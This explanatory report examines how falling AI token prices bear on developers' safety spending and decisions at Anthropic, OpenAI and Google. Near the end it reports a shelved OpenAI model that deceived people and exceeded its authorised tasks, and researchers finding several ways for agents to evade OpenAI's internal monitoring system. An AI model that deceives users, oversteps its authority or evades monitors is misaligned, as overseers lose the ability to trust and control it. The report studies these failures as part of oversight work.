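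Enforcing usage rules also costs revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic loses little by banning a customer while computing is scarce, because it can sell the capacity to somebody else. If it had idle machines under long contracts, it would lose nearly all of the banned customer's payments. Overcapacity could therefore weaken the incentive to enforce the rules even if token prices stayed the same.

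Delaying a release probably costs a developer more than any of these checks. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, each extra month of testing would cost about $670 million in sales at October's annual rate, while the 1 per cent checks would cost about $33 million a month. A developer under pressure therefore has far more to gain from shortening its tests than from switching off an efficient classifier.

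### How OpenAI and Google can pay for safety

Companies usually record safety researchers under staff costs and their experiments under computing or research costs, so their accounts show how a developer could pay for safety work but not how much it spends on it.

OpenAI depends more on investors than Anthropic does. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats The Information's report that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122 per cent, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's loss that quarter was about 35 per cent of its revenue, although the companies may define their figures differently. OpenAI can pay for safety work while it loses money on customers, but only as long as investors expect those losses to end.

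OpenAI can also support this work through the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Most of its wealth is a stake of about 25% in OpenAI, so a price war that lowered the company's value would reduce what the foundation can give.

Google can use its advertising profits and designs its own chips, so a fall in token prices threatens its safety budget much less directly. Google also gains from Anthropic's success. Its stake in Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google may therefore recover some of the revenue it loses when a customer switches from Gemini to Claude.

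A rich parent company can protect safety work from a price war, but its managers can still choose to spend the money on something else.

### Whether lower prices changed safety decisions

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before the main price cuts of the year. It was not short of money, having raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors pressed ahead. Competition over capability is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation, but a link to token prices is only an inference, and a weak one given the timing.

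Anthropic also accepted the loss of an important customer that month when it refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models. The defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up income for some of its principles, though the company made that choice before the price war had much effect on its margins.

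Some commercial costs of a safety-focused position have little to do with price. Anthropic warns investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company also warns that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster.

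OpenAI's conduct in September is evidence that a developer can face price competition and still hold back a model over safety concerns. OpenAI had heavy losses, was cutting prices and charged less per token than Anthropic when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

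OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority, so releasing it could have driven customers away. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI would face a harder test if customers liked a model that helped attackers design a pathogen, because holding it back would bring little commercial benefit.

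METR found weaknesses at both companies in October. It tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. METR considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although Anthropic charged higher token prices, it did not have safeguards that METR could rely on.

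Two researchers, one each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR examined different things at OpenAI and Anthropic, so its findings can't be used to rank them. But a lack of money is a poor explanation for the gaps at either company, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring during a price war and Anthropic had ample cash when METR found its evidence inadequate.
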